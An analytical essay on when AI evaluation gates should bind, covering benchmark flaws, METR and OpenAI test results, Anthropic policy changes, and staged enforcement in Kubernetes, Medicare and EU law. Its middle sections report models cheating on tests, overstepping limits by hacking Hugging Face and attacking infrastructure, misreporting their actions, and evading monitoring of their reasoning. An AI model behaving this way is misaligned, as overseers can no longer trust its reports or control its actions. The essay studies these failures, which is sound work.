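Maiorano's assistant had no outside customers, so a wrong decision at his gate did little harm. OpenAI and Anthropic decide whether to release some of the world's most capable models, and both have revised tests and thresholds while relying on them. Few of these tests and thresholds were gates in the sense used so far. Some could stop a release, while others only informed the people making the decision or appeared in a published report.

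Unlike the support company's tests, many of these measure dangerous abilities, so a model that scores high needs stricter safeguards. A grader that fails good answers therefore makes a model look less capable, and so safer, than it is.

### Coding benchmarks that rejected correct solutions

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. A model reads a description of a fault and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) linked the benchmark to the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks from AI. At the time, the ability to complete software engineering tasks was a key component of the framework's "Medium" risk level for model autonomy.

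OpenAI had tried to remove faulty problems before publishing the set. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidates. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each one and found that 59.4% had serious flaws:

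- 35.5% had tests that required a particular implementation. One needed a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentioned.
- 18.8% had tests for features that the description left out. One described a single fault, but its tests covered three.
- 5.1% had other flaws.

The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a model had trouble with, and flawed problems are more common among those. It corresponds to about 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. A model that solved all the others would score 83.6%, and the best published score was 80.9%.

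The benchmark also had errors that could raise scores. All the models that OpenAI tested, including ones from Anthropic and Google, could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions, which they must have seen in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. Those problems added 6.2 points to its score, about as much as the best score had gained in six months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own evaluations, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

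OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and withdrew the recommendation five months later. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* described an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, with a researcher making the final judgment, and found 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Engineers, working five to a task, found 249 broken (34.1%). Both percentages are based on the assumption that the 445 unflagged tasks are sound.

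The best pass rate on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model at 80.3% passes 587 tasks, but the engineers counted only 482 as sound, so it must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Weak tests that accept incomplete solutions explain some of these passes, but the engineers named weak tests as the main fault in only about 69 tasks. The model therefore passed at least 36 tasks with other main faults, perhaps by guessing the missing requirements or reproducing a memorized solution.

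Neither benchmark was a release gate. OpenAI says such results inform its deployment and safety decisions, including those under the Preparedness Framework, and that flawed evaluations can misrepresent a safety case. But neither audit includes a score that would have stopped a release, or a past decision that OpenAI would now make differently. The closest link, from 2024, is to a "key component" of a risk level, which is different from a passing score.

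If OpenAI had used a pass mark, the flaws in SWE-bench Verified could have led it to apply safeguards to the wrong models. Under a rule requiring stricter safeguards for any model that scored at least 85%, a model that could solve every properly specified problem but had not been trained on the solutions might score 83.6% and avoid the safeguards, while a weaker model that had memorized the solutions might trigger them.

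### One set of test runs and three results

METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from June 2026. This is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The result depended on a single scoring rule. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that showed the expected answer.

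| How METR counts an attempt with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the lowest figure for GPT-5.6 is roughly level with that of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February. The highest figure is about 24 times as long. If the limit had been 40 hours, GPT-5.6 would have passed under the standard rule but exceeded the limit under either of the other two rules.

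METR decided to count cheating as failure before it tested the model, so nobody chose the rule to produce a convenient result. The rule is also reasonable, since a model that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can do the work. But it may underestimate the model's ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to do the work honestly. Leaving those attempts out doesn't solve the problem, because it left METR without data on several of its most informative long tasks.

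METR considers none of the three figures robust and didn't base its conclusion about risk on them. From benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, it concluded that the model was not far beyond others in software and research tasks. It therefore did not believe that the model met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. This is a sensible way to handle a broken measurement, but the conclusion then depends partly on other benchmarks, and the SWE-bench audits show that those can be broken too.

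The evaluation informed readers and perhaps OpenAI, but it didn't constrain the release decision. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post. METR reports that this review changed none of its conclusions, but it warns against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Anthropic's commitment to pause

On paper, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy bound the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Anthropic kept a commitment of this kind until February 2026, when its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced it with narrower commitments about "highly capable" models, meaning those able to dramatically accelerate the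 work of large research teams.

| | Before version 3.0 | From 24 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards, whatever competitors do | Company plans for its own safeguards, and recommendations for the whole industry that Anthropic doesn't commit to following alone |
| When Anthropic must delay | When it lacks the safeguards for the next capability level | If it is clearly ahead with a highly capable model, until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained or it loses its lead |
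| | | If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, until it matches them |

Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy no longer requires a delay when a competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards, which is the situation that matters most to critics. Firstpost quotes Anthropic as saying that it would "no longer abide by its commitment to pause", and reports that the company cited stronger competition and a lack of effective regulation. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some conclude such commitments from AI developers are worthless.

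Anthropic (2026) gives several reasons for the change. A pause by one company might make the world less safe if developers with weaker protections continued and set the pace. Governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. One company might also be unable to achieve some of the safeguards for higher levels, such as protecting a model from theft by the most capable state agencies.

Anthropic's other reason was that its capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. When in doubt, Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards.

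The difficulty of telling whether a model has crossed a threshold explains why an automatic threshold was hard to use, but it is a weaker reason for dropping the pause. A company that can't tell can still treat the model as though it had crossed the threshold, as Anthropic did. The argument about competitors supports dropping the pause more directly, because it would apply even if the tests were perfect. Whether that argument is right depends on how competitors and governments would respond to a pause, which none of these tests measures.

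On 10 February, two weeks before the new version of its policy, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research. It added that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out a crossing with confidence, and that doing so needed more subjective judgment than it would like. The record therefore supports the charge that Anthropic weakened a commitment when it could see that the commitment might soon apply. It doesn't show that the company did so to release a particular model. No model had officially failed, and Anthropic says openly that it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels.

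Two earlier revisions were more closely tied to an actual problem. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. It also admitted that some tests were not designed to establish a safety margin the policy required, and it removed the fixed margin. It argued that short deadlines led to rushed tests and that nobody could yet predict the margin reliably. Both arguments are plausible, and Anthropic disclosed the breaches itself, but each revision loosened or removed a requirement the company had failed to meet.

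In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its "ASL-3" security standard, removing the requirement to protect models against sophisticated insiders. It first activated the ASL-3 safeguards that same month. The company said that the dangers behind the standard came mainly from large numbers of users getting around a model's restrictions, and that few employees would be able to steal a model.

### Capability thresholds reworded between releases

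Anthropic revised the new policy four times in less than five months. Two of its capability thresholds changed considerably between version 3.0 and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

| Threshold | February 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New chemical or biological weapons | The model significantly helps people such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing | The model can replace scarce experts, so that a well-resourced team could do the whole job without one of the world's few leading specialists |
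| Damage from those weapons | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Automated research | The model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation |

The weapons threshold became harder to reach in one respect and easier in another. A model that helped a team considerably but couldn't replace a leading specialist might have crossed the February threshold but not the July one. A model that could replace such a specialist for a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19 would cross only the July threshold. Anthropic made this change in May and says the new wording better tracks the danger it is concerned about, so it regards the revision as a correction in the sense used earlier. Applying both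 wordings to the same models and publishing both results would show whether the revision was a correction in practice.

The research threshold, which is meant to capture the start of rapid self-improvement, was harder to define, and Anthropic concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". The February wording could refer either to faster progress overall or to more productive researchers, and in April Anthropic chose faster progress. In July it specified that progress must reach twice its earlier rate, not twice what it would have been without AI tools. Suppose AI progress had been running at 10 points a year on some index and a chip shortage would have slowed it to 4, but AI tools kept it at 10. The tools would have more than doubled progress compared with what would have happened without them, but progress would have to reach 20 points a year to cross the threshold.

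These definitions affect delays as well as reporting. Anthropic intends the research threshold to match its definition of a "highly capable" model, and both of the remaining commitments to delay depend on that term. A change in the definition can therefore change when Anthropic has to delay, even if the wording of the commitments stays the same. Since April, the policy has also explicitly allowed the company to pause in other circumstances, without requiring it to.

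### OpenAI's rules after the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's revisions in the summer of 2026 mostly made its rules stricter. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, isolated its training systems more strictly, expanded monitoring and "strengthened alignment training and thresholds". It held back some larger training runs until it had set higher safety and security requirements, and restarted the largest on 28 August. The post doesn't give the old or new values of the alignment thresholds, so outsiders can't tell how much stricter they became.

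OpenAI also added a check that, by its own description, could block a model from being used within the company. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, the model it was preparing to release, lists "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use" among the new protections.

The published definition of dangerous cyber ability seems to have stayed the same. At the end of October, Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) still cited the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework. Under that version, a model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. OpenAI must then halt development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

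This threshold constrained how OpenAI developed and released Astra, but it didn't prohibit the release. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that in August OpenAI paused parts of its work on the model and said it would still release it eventually. On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were sufficient for release, and the launch began two days later. Because OpenAI announced both judgments together, the public never saw a period in which the model was officially Critical and its safeguards were officially inadequate. That could reflect good preparation, since the delays came before the formal finding, but it also means the case doesn't show what OpenAI would do if a model reached the threshold before the safeguards were ready.

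OpenAI changed the tests behind the finding during the assessment. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but some of the answers might have been in its training data. OpenAI built a new version of the benchmark from 20 flaws that had become public more recently, and experts tested the model on a well-protected browser and operating system. The Critical threshold describes an ability rather than a score, so replacing the benchmark didn't change the threshold.

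OpenAI used the incident to build a test for the other danger, a model that exceeds its instructions. It gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and watched whether they attacked the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its usual safeguards, attempted this in 56% of cases and Astra in none. Two days later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gave 48% for Sol and again zero for Astra. The figures for Sol may differ because OpenAI used another version of the test or counted differently. The difference doesn't affect the comparison between the models, but it would change a threshold set at, say, half of Sol's rate.

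A perfect result on a test modelled on one incident gives limited reassurance about other incidents. The UK's AI Security Institute found that, in simulations, Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to attack software suppliers without authorisation, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The two tests covered different situations, so both results can be right.

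### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but announced on 28 September that it would not. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what work it had done. In tests, the model sometimes continued without asking permission, used outside tools when it was unsafe to do so, and misreported its own actions.

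OpenAI had chosen what to test before it judged the model, so it didn't invent these concerns afterward to explain its decision. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published 25 days earlier, already had sections on obeying restrictions and on deceiving users. The first included tests of whether a model respects warnings and accepts a refusal from an automated reviewer. The second included tests of whether a model is deceptive about coding work and what it tells the user when its search tool is broken.

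It is not known whether OpenAI had also fixed the required scores. In its statements to the press, OpenAI named the qualities on which the model fell short but gave no scores or pass marks. It did compare the model with its predecessor, which had shown less deceptive behaviour, so the decision resembles the relative gate described earlier. Jain also spoke of a trade-off. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the new model was better at finishing difficult tasks, and that OpenAI finds it hard to make a model persistent without making it exceed its limits. This suggests that people stopped the release after weighing the results, and that no rule stopped it automatically.

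The decision is still good evidence that safety tests can stop a release when stopping is expensive. OpenAI had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding product Codex, and it cancelled the launch the day before its developer conference. But the decision may have been easier because, three days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that another model had bypassed network restrictions during training, and it had stopped most work with its most capable models. A release that week would have drawn criticism whatever the test results.

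### The release that followed

OpenAI kept the underlying model. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company planned to investigate the cause and then use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. This is the obvious fix, but it risks the reward hacking described earlier if OpenAI uses the same kinds of tests to assign the rewards and then to evaluate the result.

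OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). According to its system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work and showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning.

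Omitting obstacles is similar to one of the two faults that had stopped GPT-6.1, which was failing to tell users accurately about its work. OpenAI may have judged the new lapse much milder, since leaving out an obstacle is less serious than misreporting an action. It may also have accepted somewhat worse reporting because the model stayed within its scope, or it may have lowered its standard. Comparable scores for GPT-6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 on the same tests, with the pass marks and the dates when OpenAI set them, would distinguish these explanations.

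## When criteria are settled enough to bind

Criteria drift may never stop completely, so a company that waits for a final standard may never have a binding gate. A gate is ready to bind when the standard changes slowly enough, and the judge applies it accurately enough, for blocking to prevent more harm than it causes. To assess this, a company can measure how much people agree when applying the standard, how often the judge is wrong when checked against fresh labels, how many verdicts change between versions of the standard, and how often new outputs require a new criterion.

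### Agreement between people

If two experts apply the same rubric to a reply and disagree, one of them will think the judge is wrong. Google's Chrome for Developers guide, *Build an expert judge*, recommends that experts label 30 to 50 outputs as pass or fail and revise the rubric until their agreement, measured by kappa, reaches at least 0.61. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on when models can replace human annotators, recommends its test wherever human agreement is at least 0.2 on a similar scale. If half of the outputs are good and half are bad, 0.61 means that two people agree on about 80% of them, and 0.2 means they agree on 60%.

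Both numbers are conventions, and a small sample can't show whether a team is above or below them. With 40 labels, half of them good, a measured kappa of 0.61 has a 95% interval from about 0.36 to 0.85. Kappa also depends on the proportion of outputs that are good. If 92% of the support company's conversations are good and two experts agree on 94% of them, kappa is only 0.59. The company would fall below the guide's minimum even though its experts seldom disagree. It should therefore have them label roughly equal numbers of good and bad conversations.

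A company with a single expert can only check whether she agrees with herself. Chrome for Developers suggests that she relabel a random 10% of the outputs a week later without seeing her old labels. With 50 outputs, that is only five, and an expert who reverses one label in ten would still repeat all five 59% of the time, so relabelling all 50 would be better. According to hamel.dev, reading the judge's written explanations made the expert at Honeycomb realise that he had been treating certain edge cases inconsistently.

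High agreement between experts doesn't show that the standard is right. Two experts who learned a refund policy from the same outdated handbook will agree and both be wrong.

### The judge's mistakes on fresh labels

The company also needs to measure how often its judge fails good conversations and passes bad ones, using labels that nobody consulted while writing the judge's prompt. Chrome for Developers recommends a final test on 15 to 20 such labels. If ten of the replies are bad, a judge that misses one bad reply in five has a 38% chance of catching at least nine. A test this small can reveal a very poor judge, but it can't estimate error rates precisely enough to correct a pass rate.

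Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical test that an LLM judge either passes or fails. At least three people and the judge label the same 50 to 100 items. The researchers leave out one person at a time and compare how well that person and the judge each agree with the remaining people. They calculate the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the judge. The judge wins against that person if its share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance. It passes the test if it wins against at least half of the people.

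The allowance reflects the higher cost of human labels. Calderon and colleagues used 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. They describe the requirement to win against half of the people as adjustable and suggest a stricter one where the stakes are high.

The choice of allowance can decide the result. Suppose three experts and the judge label 100 conversations. On 12 of them, the judge contradicts all three experts. On another 30, one expert disagrees with the other two and the judge sides with the two; each expert is the one who disagrees on ten of these. On the remaining 58, all four agree. Compared with any one expert, the judge does better on 10 conversations, worse on 12 and equally well on 78. The judge therefore does at least as well as the expert on 88% of conversations, and the expert does at least as well as the judge on 90%. With an allowance of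 0.2, the judge passes easily. With 0.1, it narrowly fails once the test corrects for making three comparisons.

A release gate that uses this judge could be badly wrong even if the judge passes the test, because the test counts disagreements but ignores their direction. If all 12 contradictions are false fails, they lower the pass rate by 12 percentage points. The test can also approve a judge that never fails anything. If 92 of the 100 conversations are good and the experts always agree, such a judge is worse than each expert on only eight conversations, well within an allowance of 0.2. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version of the test for samples this unbalanced.

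The original test requires the same people to label every item. Omar and colleagues, three of whom also co-wrote the earlier paper, removed this requirement. Their test repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the judge's, and measures how much agreement falls. By default, disagreement may grow by at most 10%. For example, if human agreement is 0.6, agreement with the judge included must stay above 0.56 by a margin unlikely to be due to chance. Their measure of agreement also corrects for chance, so a judge that passes everything would do badly.

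Omar and colleagues tried 18 models as judges on 20 datasets and found that about 100 items were often enough. The judges passed in 35% of the combinations tested, and in 47% when each judge used whichever of five prompting methods worked best for it. Part of that increase may come from having five chances to pass instead of one. Success depended mainly on the task, so a team can't assume that a judge that passed elsewhere will also pass on the team's conversations.

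### Changes in verdicts and in criteria

To find out whether the standard is still changing, the company can keep a fixed set of 200 recorded conversations and regrade them with every new version of the rubric. Suppose that between versions 4 and 5, eight conversations change from fail to pass and six from pass to fail. The number of passes rises by only two, but 14 verdicts (7%) have changed. The company should also run version 4 twice, because an LLM judge can grade the same conversation differently each time. If four verdicts change between those two runs, the revision probably accounts for about ten of the 14.

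Zhang and Yang's 10% limit on changed anchor verdicts would be too loose a test of stability here, because a build with 184 passes drops below the threshold of 180 after a net loss of five, or 2.5% of the conversations. The limit should depend on how far above the threshold the company's builds usually score.

A frozen set can't reveal changes on conversations unlike those it contains, such as the damage one revision did in the cloud-security study. A low flip rate may also mean only that nobody has looked for faults in the rubric lately.

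The company therefore has to keep reading new conversations and record each one that needs a criterion the rubric lacks. The stopping rule in hamel.dev is to start with about 30 examples and continue until no new kinds of failure appear. If 30 conversations in a row reveal nothing new, the true rate of conversations that need a new criterion could still be as high as one in ten, at 95% confidence. At that rate, about 20 of the 200 conversations in each test would raise an issue the rubric doesn't cover. To be equally confident that the rate is below 1%, the expert would have to read about 300 conversations in a row without finding anything new.

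This count depends on the reader's attention, since a tired expert will find fewer new criteria. It also has to restart when the assistant moves to a new model.

### What binding costs

These measurements aren't enough to decide whether a gate should bind, because that also depends on how much harm its mistakes do. Suppose 10% of the company's builds are bad, and the gate stops 80% of the bad builds and 30% of the good ones. Out of 100 builds, it stops 8 of the 10 bad ones and 27 of the 90 good ones, so 27 of the 35 builds it stops (77%) are good.

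If the alternative is to release every build, binding prevents 8 wrongful releases and causes 27 wrongful blocks. It pays only if a wrongful release costs more than 27/8, or about 3.4 times as much as a wrongful block. A more accurate judge changes this considerably:

| Out of 100 builds, 10 of them bad | Gate stops 30% of good builds | Gate stops 5% of good builds |
|---|---|---|
| Bad builds stopped | 8 | 8 |
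| Good builds stopped | 27 | 4.5 |
| Share of blocks that are wrongful | 77% | 36% |
| Binding pays if a wrongful release costs at least | 3.4 times a wrongful block | 0.56 times a wrongful block |

If a wrongful block costs the company $2,000 in delay and engineers' time, and a wrongful release costs $5,000 in refunds and complaints, the ratio of release cost to block cost is 2.5. The company should make the more accurate gate binding and leave the other advisory.

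The break-even ratio rises as the share of bad builds falls. If 2% of builds are bad, the ratio is 18 for the gate that stops 30% of good builds and 3 for the gate that stops 5%. A careful engineering team therefore needs a more accurate gate than a careless team.

When a gate is advisory, some builds are usually still blocked, because somebody may read the result and act on it. Suppose a reviewer looks at every build that fails and releases 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Per 100 builds, a binding gate stops 0.8 more bad ones than the reviewer does, and 24.3 more good ones. Binding is better only if a wrongful release does at least about 30 times as much harm as a wrongful block, or 5 times with the more accurate gate, leaving aside the reviewer's time.

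If the reviewer can't tell good builds from bad ones and releases the same share of each, the ratio returns to 3.4, whatever that share is. So the case for a binding gate depends heavily on how well reviewers can tell the two apart.

### From logging to blocking

The break-even ratio is simply the number of wrongful blocks divided by the number of rightful ones. A company can therefore estimate it by having a person decide about each failed build before the gate becomes binding. This is one of four stages through which a new check or a whole rubric can pass:

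| Stage | What happens when a build fails | What the company learns |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Only the rubric's owners see the result | How often builds fail before engineers adapt to the check |
| Warn | Engineers see the failed conversations but may release the build | Whether they understand the check and can fix what it flags |
| Hold | The release waits until a person decides | How many of the failures are wrongful |
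| Block | The release stops | Very little, unless someone still reviews some of the blocks |

Logging comes before warnings because engineers can't tailor a build to a check they haven't seen. Once they see the warnings, the results also reflect their attempts to pass the check.

The hold stage supplies the estimate slowly. If a reviewer releases nine of the first 12 held builds and keeps three back, the ratio of released to kept builds is 3, with a 95% interval from about 0.75 to 17. A company with weekly builds could wait more than a year for a useful estimate. It can get a rougher one sooner from the judge's errors on single conversations, because every build supplies 200 conversations. The reviewer should also read some conversations that passed, because held builds provide no information about the bad builds that got through.

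The length of each stage should depend more on the number of results than on the calendar. A company that builds daily gathers far more evidence in two months than one that builds monthly.

### Two versions at once in Kubernetes

Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system, runs software on groups of computers in units called pods. Its built-in gate, Pod Security Admission, works in stages and compares each new pod's settings with one of three official policies, called privileged, baseline and restricted. The privileged policy allows everything.

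Kubernetes' *Pod Security Admission* defines three modes. Enforce mode rejects pods that violate a policy, audit mode adds a note to a log, and warn mode shows the user a warning. Operators can use all three at once and set a different policy and policy version for each. The example in Kubernetes' *Enforce Pod Security Standards with Namespace Labels* rejects pods that violate the baseline policy but only logs and warns about violations of the stricter restricted policy.

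Operators can also enforce one version of a policy while they try out another. Kubernetes' *Enforcing Pod Security Standards* advises anyone who keeps enforce mode on an older version to set audit and warn to the latest version of the same policy. Pods that meet the old version continue to run, and the operators see which would fail the new one. The support company could likewise let version 1 of its rubric block builds while version 2 only produces warnings.

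This design replaced an earlier feature that failed partly because it had no trial or audit mode, and operators needed policies that covered everything before they could switch it on, according to Kubernetes' design proposal, *KEP-2579* (2021). Now, when an operator changes the enforced policy, the system checks the pods already running and reports violations as warnings. The operator can also request this check without changing anything. At the support company, the equivalent would be to grade the current release under version 2 before version 2 becomes binding.

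Kubernetes keeps old policy definitions indefinitely, so an operator can stay on one for years. But it defaults to the latest version, and anyone who doesn't choose a version may get a new standard with the next upgrade. A company that copies this design should make a fixed version the default.

The comparison has limits. Pod Security Admission reads settings, so the same pod under the same version of a policy always gets the same result, while an LLM judge can vary from run to run. To keep version 1 of its gate available, the support company would also have to preserve the judge, which it can do reliably only with a model it runs itself. Kubernetes also has no hold mode like Maiorano's HOLD verdict or the review mode of Zeloni and colleagues.

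### Medicare's display period for changed measures

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the US agency that runs Medicare, rates private health plans from one to five stars using dozens of measures. It often has to revise these measures, and its regulation (eCFR, *Adding, updating, and removing measures*) distinguishes substantive changes from non-substantive ones.

CMS can make non-substantive changes to a measure that already counts towards star ratings, such as updating clinical codes, clarifying documentation requirements or adding data sources. After a substantive change, CMS must publish results for the new version on a display page for at least two years before that version counts towards the ratings. Meanwhile, CMS may continue to score plans on the old version. If CMS finds problems with a new measure's reliability or validity, the measure stays on the display page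 longer.

For example, the Pharmacy Quality Alliance (PQA), which maintains the medication adherence measures, describes a plan to adjust them for patients' social and economic circumstances. CMS would first show the adjusted versions on the 2026 display page while the old ones still counted. Kubernetes likewise recommends keeping the old version binding while the new one is on trial.

A measure that returns to the ratings after a substantive change doesn't get its full weight at once. CMS's *2026 Star Ratings Measures and Weights* lists two such measures, on maintaining physical and mental health, with a weight of 1 in the 2026 ratings and 3 from 2027. CMS also calculates how much each plan has improved since the previous year, and the rules in the eCFR exclude any measure with a substantive change from that comparison.

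The regulation is a precedent for staged enforcement, but it isn't evidence that two years is the right period or that the ratings became fairer. Two years covers two rounds of yearly ratings, but the support company would get 100 builds in that time. The distinction between kinds of change is also harder to apply to a rubric for an LLM judge, because a revision that reads like a clarification can replace the standard. The company should therefore classify a revision by the verdicts it changes.

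### Europe's postponed rules for high-risk AI

The European Union faced a similar decision about its AI Act. The Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit assessment, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the technical standards for complying with them were not ready. According to the National Law Review, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI inside products such as toys and medical devices.

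Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible, argued that the delay would ensure that "standards, specifications and guidelines" were in place first (reported in TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*). This is reasonable, because a company that had to comply without the standards would have to guess at their requirements and might have to redo the work once they were published. Two companies could also interpret the same duty differently, as two experts can with a vague rubric.

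The main argument against the delay is that it may let systems already on the market escape the rules. Soares (2026) explains in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that the Act doesn't apply retroactively, so a hiring system that goes on sale before the new date may stay exempt indefinitely unless its maker changes it significantly. Critics whom Soares interviewed before the final vote expected companies to rush risky systems to market for this reason. It is too early to tell whether companies have done so.

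The exemption for existing systems makes part of this gap permanent, and the delay makes the gap larger. If existing systems had a later deadline instead of an exemption, the delay would leave only a temporary gap. At the support company, the problem would mostly disappear, because each weekly build has to pass the version then in force. It would matter for a product whose makers rarely update it.

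The law firm Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the Commission had proposed linking the start of the EU's duties for high-risk AI to the readiness of the standards, but that the final law sets fixed dates that apply regardless. A fixed date lets companies plan and prevents anyone from putting off the rules by delaying the standards, but it may arrive before the standards are ready. In October 2026, the legal consultant Andres Ojaver still described the work on harmonised standards as protracted, according to Report's *Mandatory requirements for high-risk AI systems in EU postponed* (2026).

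A company can combine the two approaches by making version 2 binding when the measurements reach agreed values and also setting a date by which a named person must make it binding, extend the trial with written reasons, or drop it. Without the date, a trial can continue for years because nobody decides to end it.

### Reasons to bind early

Supporters of early enforcement can argue that people ignore advisory gates. The practitioner's guide *Kubernetes Pod Security Standards* reports that operators also sometimes mistake warnings for protection, although warnings block nothing. This is one practitioner's observation, and it doesn't show how common the mistake is. A company can measure how often its own engineers ignore warnings by counting the builds they release after a warning without fixing anything or explaining why.

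If engineers do ignore the warnings, waiting ten weeks to make the less accurate gate in the earlier example binding would let through an average of 0.8 bad builds that a binding gate would have stopped. A binding gate would also have blocked 2.7 good ones. Whether the company should have acted sooner again depends on how much harm each kind of error does, but a hold stage with a competent reviewer would have prevented most errors of both kinds.

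A standard can change regularly and still bind. This answers another argument, that waiting for criteria to settle makes no sense because they never stop changing. The cycle of reviewing outputs and revising the judge "never truly ends", according to hamel.dev, and Commey treats evaluation as "continuous rather than gated", with a new test after every change to a prompt or model. But if the support company revises its rubric every month, each new version can produce warnings for a month while the previous one blocks builds. The gate then always enforces a standard that is at most a month or two old.

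Enforcing a standard that is still being revised works only if each revision changes few verdicts. If every new version reversed a fifth of them, a gate enforcing the old version would block many builds for reasons the company had already abandoned. Frequent reversals between versions are therefore a better reason to delay enforcement than the expectation of further changes.

The strongest argument for speed is that some harms are urgent. Pala (2026), in *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*, reports that the EU law postponing the high-risk duties also bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban applies from December 2026, so legislators didn't treat every part of the law as equally unfinished.

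The cost rule supports this distinction. If a build that promises illegal refunds would cost the support company $100,000, 50 times the cost of a wrongful block, a binding gate saves money even if it stops 30% of good builds, and even compared with leaving the decision to a reviewer who is right nine times out of ten. The same inaccurate gate would be a poor way to enforce politeness, because a missed violation would cost much less.

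### Binding only the stable checks

The company can decide separately for each criterion in its rubric, because judges can be reliable on one question and unreliable on another within the same task. Most judges passed Calderon and colleagues' test for the coherence and relevance of summaries but failed it for consistency and fluency. On images of skin lesions, all the judges passed for colour but had difficulty with asymmetry and irregular borders. These were older models, such as GPT-4o, but Omar and colleagues also found large differences between tasks.

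Chrome for Developers also sets different targets for different faults. In its example of an app that writes company mottos, the judge should catch every toxic motto, even if it sometimes rejects a harmless one. For brand fit, wrongly accepting a motto and wrongly rejecting one are equally bad, so the target balances the two.

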